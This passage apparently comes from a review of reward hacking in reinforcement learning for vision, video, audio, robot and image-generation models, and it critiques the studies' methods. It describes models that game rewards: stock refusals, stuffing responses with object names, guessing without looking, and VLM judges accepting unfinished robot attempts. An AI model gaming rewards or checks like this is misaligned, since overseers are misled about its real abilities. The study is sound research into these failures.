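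The training algorithm also affects how often models hack the reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request. The hacking rate was 48 to 53% with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same request, and 67 to 68% with a related algorithm, RLOO. With a third, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The reward rose more slowly with GRPO than with the other two, so GRPO's advantage might shrink with longer training.

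### Points for naming objects

The reward with visual evidence was meant to check whether a response fits the picture. A VLM first listed what each training image shows, with 19 items on average. A program then added two terms to the answer-aware reward:

evidence bonus = 1.5 × √(share of the listed items that the response mentions)

invention penalty = 2 × (share of the response's content words that are on neither the list nor the reference answer)

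new reward = answer-aware reward + 0.5 × evidence bonus − 0.8 × invention penalty

A response can earn the bonus just by naming listed objects, even if it says nothing true or relevant about them. Naming them also lowers the invention penalty, because each one adds to the number of acceptable words. Suppose a response has 40 content words, of which 20 match the reference answer and none names a listed object. Adding the names of five listed objects would raise its score by about 0.42 points, even after the length penalty. The invention penalty also shares a fault with CIDEr and SPICE, since it treats a correct word as invented if neither text includes it.

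With this reward, the smallest model's hacking rate was 27.7%, compared with 25.5% for the answer-aware reward. The difference is about seven responses on a test set of 320 requests, which could easily be chance. But the rate was also 2.2 to 3.4 points higher for the three larger models, so the extra terms clearly did not help and probably did some harm. Keyword stuffing is a plausible explanation, but the hacking rate doesn't measure it directly, because the judge's instructions cover refusals and generic replies, not irrelevant lists of objects.

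Yao and colleagues argue that a better verifier solves the problem. They replaced the two keyword terms with a verdict from Qwen3-VL-235B, worth between −1 and +1 points, on whether the response's main claims were grounded in the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They describe this as changing only the verifier, but the task changed too. They tested the keyword version on the refusal task and the VLM version on questions about charts, where hacking was already much rarer. Checking the evidence may simply help on chart questions, even with keywords.

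The same model also served as verifier and final evaluator. If it misreads a kind of chart, training can reward claims based on that misreading, and the evaluation will miss the error. The fall of 1.5 points may reflect better grounding, or the trained model may have learned what this judge accepts. Testing both verifiers on both tasks, with people or an unrelated model as the evaluator, would separate these explanations.

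In one of their chart experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the format of the answer. The reward grew 4.7-fold, while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. This result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

### Correct answers learned without images

Those rewards gave high scores to some bad responses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* shows that even an accurate reward can fail to teach a model to use the image. Half of its reward is for a correct answer, checked against a known solution, and half is for the right format. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and varied what came with each problem during training. The table gives the gains over the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

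| Shown during training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested with grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Text derived from the diagram | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Training with grey images produced 52% of the gain from training with real diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 78%. The share was almost the same (51%) on problems where the untrained model already gave answers in a readable form, which suggests that the gain from grey images didn't come mainly from learning to do so. The models probably became better at reasoning about information they could already get from a diagram.

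The last column shows why removing images only at test time can mislead. Every version needed the diagrams to do well, so all of them would pass an image-removal test, even those trained without diagrams.

A task that can't be solved without looking at the image gave the opposite result. The researchers drew plots with labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many plots were paired with a similar plot for which the same question had a different answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on grey images with the same questions and reward gave essentially no gain. Across four pairs of runs, the models trained on real plots were 35 percentage points more accurate after 30 steps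 than those trained on grey images.

The reward tracked this progress poorly. It passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but accuracy on some of the held-out plots kept rising until step 75.

Longer training on ordinary problems could even damage visual grounding. Over 400 training steps on Geometry3K with real diagrams, the smaller model's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%. But when the model had to give the coordinates of a named point in pairs of plots, the share of pairs it got entirely right fell from 45.5% to about 41%. This run also retrained the part of the model that processes images, so the drop may depend on that choice.

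The remedy was to change the training questions and keep the same reward. Accuracy on the 20-point plots rose by 27.5 percentage points when a third of the training questions were about plots and by 33.0 when all of them were, but fell by 1.0 when none were. The mixture also preserved the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, while training on plots alone lowered it from 50.9% to 41.9%. Each figure comes from a single run. The plots are also artificial, and it is much harder to guarantee that a question about a photograph can't be answered from common sense.

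### When a model stops following a video

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, name guessing from language instead of looking as a main pattern in multimodal models. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, studied when this begins during training and whether a penalty can reverse it. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and tested it on multiple-choice questions from a different dataset. The test compared its answers before and after the frames were put in random order. An answer that stayed the same counted as a sign that the model was not following the video. The training reward could include a penalty:

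reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × right format − λ × (correct and unchanged after shuffling)

Each term in the formula is 1 or 0, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed at about 75 to 78% until step 16, rose sharply by step 24, and levelled off at 91%. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same result. The table shows the percentages reached with each penalty.

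| Penalty strength λ | Unchanged answers | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 |

With λ = 1, the share of unchanged answers climbed to about 89% before the penalty eventually brought it down. Xu also added this penalty to the unpenalised model at different stages, for 50 steps each time. It brought the share down to 60% when added before the sharp rise, but left it between 78 and 88% when added well after. The penalty may only have needed more time after a late start, since the model trained with λ = 1 from the beginning also took more than 50 steps to recover.

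Xu attributes the lost accuracy to the removal of correct guesses that never depended on the video. The penalty could also explain the loss. Shuffling changes only the order of the frames, so a model can tell the colour of a car from any one frame and answer correctly for both the original and the shuffled video. With λ = 1, answering correctly both times earns 0 points, less than the 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The penalty therefore discourages correct answers to every question that doesn't depend on frame order.

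The figures fit a mixture of the two explanations. Correct answers that changed after shuffling rose from 4% of all questions without a penalty to 17% with the strongest one, so the model may have learned to use the order of events more. But correct answers that did not change fell by 40 percentage points. A model could also avoid the penalty by giving a different answer whenever the frames look out of order, and it would still pass the test, which uses the same shuffling. The experiment shows that the penalty controls sensitivity to frame order. Showing that it controls whether the model uses the video to answer would require a different test, such as removing the video.

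### Answering audio questions from the picture

A model can also use the image when it shouldn't. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, tested models that take both images and sound. They paired clips with opposite answers to the same question, such as whether a cello can be heard, and swapped the images and the audio to get all four combinations. For each combination, they measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". The image effect is the average change from swapping only the image, and the audio effect is the average change from swapping only the audio.

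shortcut index = size of image effect / (size of image effect + size of audio effect)

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. Suppose a model's preference for "yes" is 2.0 when it gets both the image and sound of a cello, 0.5 when it gets only one of them, and −1.0 when it gets neither. The image and the sound each raise the preference by 1.5, so the index is 0.5. The real models scored between about 0.42 and 0.57, so the picture influenced their answers about as much as the sound did. They would often have been right on ordinary clips, because the visible instrument is usually the one playing.

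Ma and Lin then tried three rewards in which a judge scored the model's description of the visual and audio input. In one, the judge graded the description directly. In the other two, the judge had to answer the question from the description alone, an idea similar to CapRL's. All three rewards increased the image effect. Direct grading didn't change the audio effect, probably because the judge awarded points for the visual description about three times as often as for the audio one.

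Reinforcement learning without the judges also increased the image effect, about twice as much as it increased the audio effect, so the judges were not the only cause. The shortcut index barely changed in any of these runs. The largest increase was 0.019, for the direct grades, so the clearer finding is that none of the rewards removed the shortcut.

Training on the swapped clips worked much better than adding a judge, just as changing the examples had helped more with the plots. Ma and Lin labelled each combination with the answer that its audio supports, so the picture no longer predicted the label. On held-out questions, the index fell 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. When picture and sound disagreed, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. The improvement lasted through another 8,274 steps of reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward.

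### False successes in robot control

In robot control, a VLM can score a recording of an attempt as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used these scores as rewards to train a simulated robot arm and compared them with the simulator's own record of success. In the Assemble-Nut task, the VLM gave a score of 1 before the arm had finished. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

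Their solution keeps the VLM and rewrites its instructions. A second VLM proposes new wording, tests it on a few expert demonstrations, and keeps it if this score improves:

score = share of unfinished attempts rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

For a can-moving task, the rewritten instructions reduced false successes from 26.1% to 0%, but the share of real successes that the VLM recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. This can still help training, because a missed success slows learning, while a false one gives the robot something to exploit. But the search could also settle on instructions that make the VLM reject everything, since that would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid this, Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search from several starting points.

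These percentages come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so the VLM probably makes more mistakes on new attempts. The robots' performance is stronger evidence. The new instructions raised true success rates by up to 40% in simulation. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, they worked about as well as a hand-written success check, though that result averages only three runs.

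By this standard, a judge's overall accuracy is weak evidence that it is safe to use as a reward. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which did comparatively well in the grid-world test, accepted many failed runs that a model in training could learn to imitate.

### The same pattern in generated images

When a model generates pictures, the reward scores the image instead of the text. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on several rewards. A reward that predicts human preference led to oversaturated colours, and one that uses an object detector led to simple scenes with centred objects. Training on each raised its own score while scores for other qualities fell, much as captioners trained on METEOR had lost CIDEr points. All the rewards also led to distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

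To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested the rewards on 202 image pairs in which people had labelled one image distorted and the other undistorted. The preference reward favoured the undistorted image in 53% of pairs, close to chance. UnifiedReward, a multimodal reward model, scored 65%, but this counts 92 ties as half right. A VLM with a prompt tuned to detect distortions scored 80%.

Adding this detector to training on the preference reward raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58. GPT-4o's ratings only partly support the claim that the original rewards made images less realistic. Training on the preference reward alone lowered the rating from 0.55 to 0.47 for the larger generator but raised it from 0.36 to 0.45 for the smaller one. Either the smaller generator's images improved overall despite the distortions, or GPT-4o also missed many of them.

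### What the results were checked against

These studies differ greatly in how they established that an output was good or bad:

| Finding | Checked against |
|---|---|
| Self-praising captions (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1's verdicts |
| Better captions from checklists (Huang and colleagues) | Verdicts of GPT-4.1 and other models, and human rankings |
| Needless refusals and the effect of each verifier (Yao and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-235B's verdicts |
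| Gains from training on grey images (*Same Reward, Different Skills*) | Exact answers |
| Sensitivity to frame order (Xu) | Answer keys and unchanged answers |
| Use of images for audio questions (Ma and Lin) | Dataset labels and swapped clips |
| False successes in robot control (Gumbsch and colleagues) | The simulator's record, or a hand-written check on the real robot |
| Rewards that overlook distortions (Hong and colleagues) | Human labels |
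| Realism after training (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-4o's ratings |

All the exact checks come from tasks with short answers or a defined goal. For free descriptions of images, where CIDEr training caused the most trouble, the evidence comes mainly from other models. Huang and colleagues' human study is the exception, but its experts ranked whole captions, so they could prefer one that still contained an invented object.
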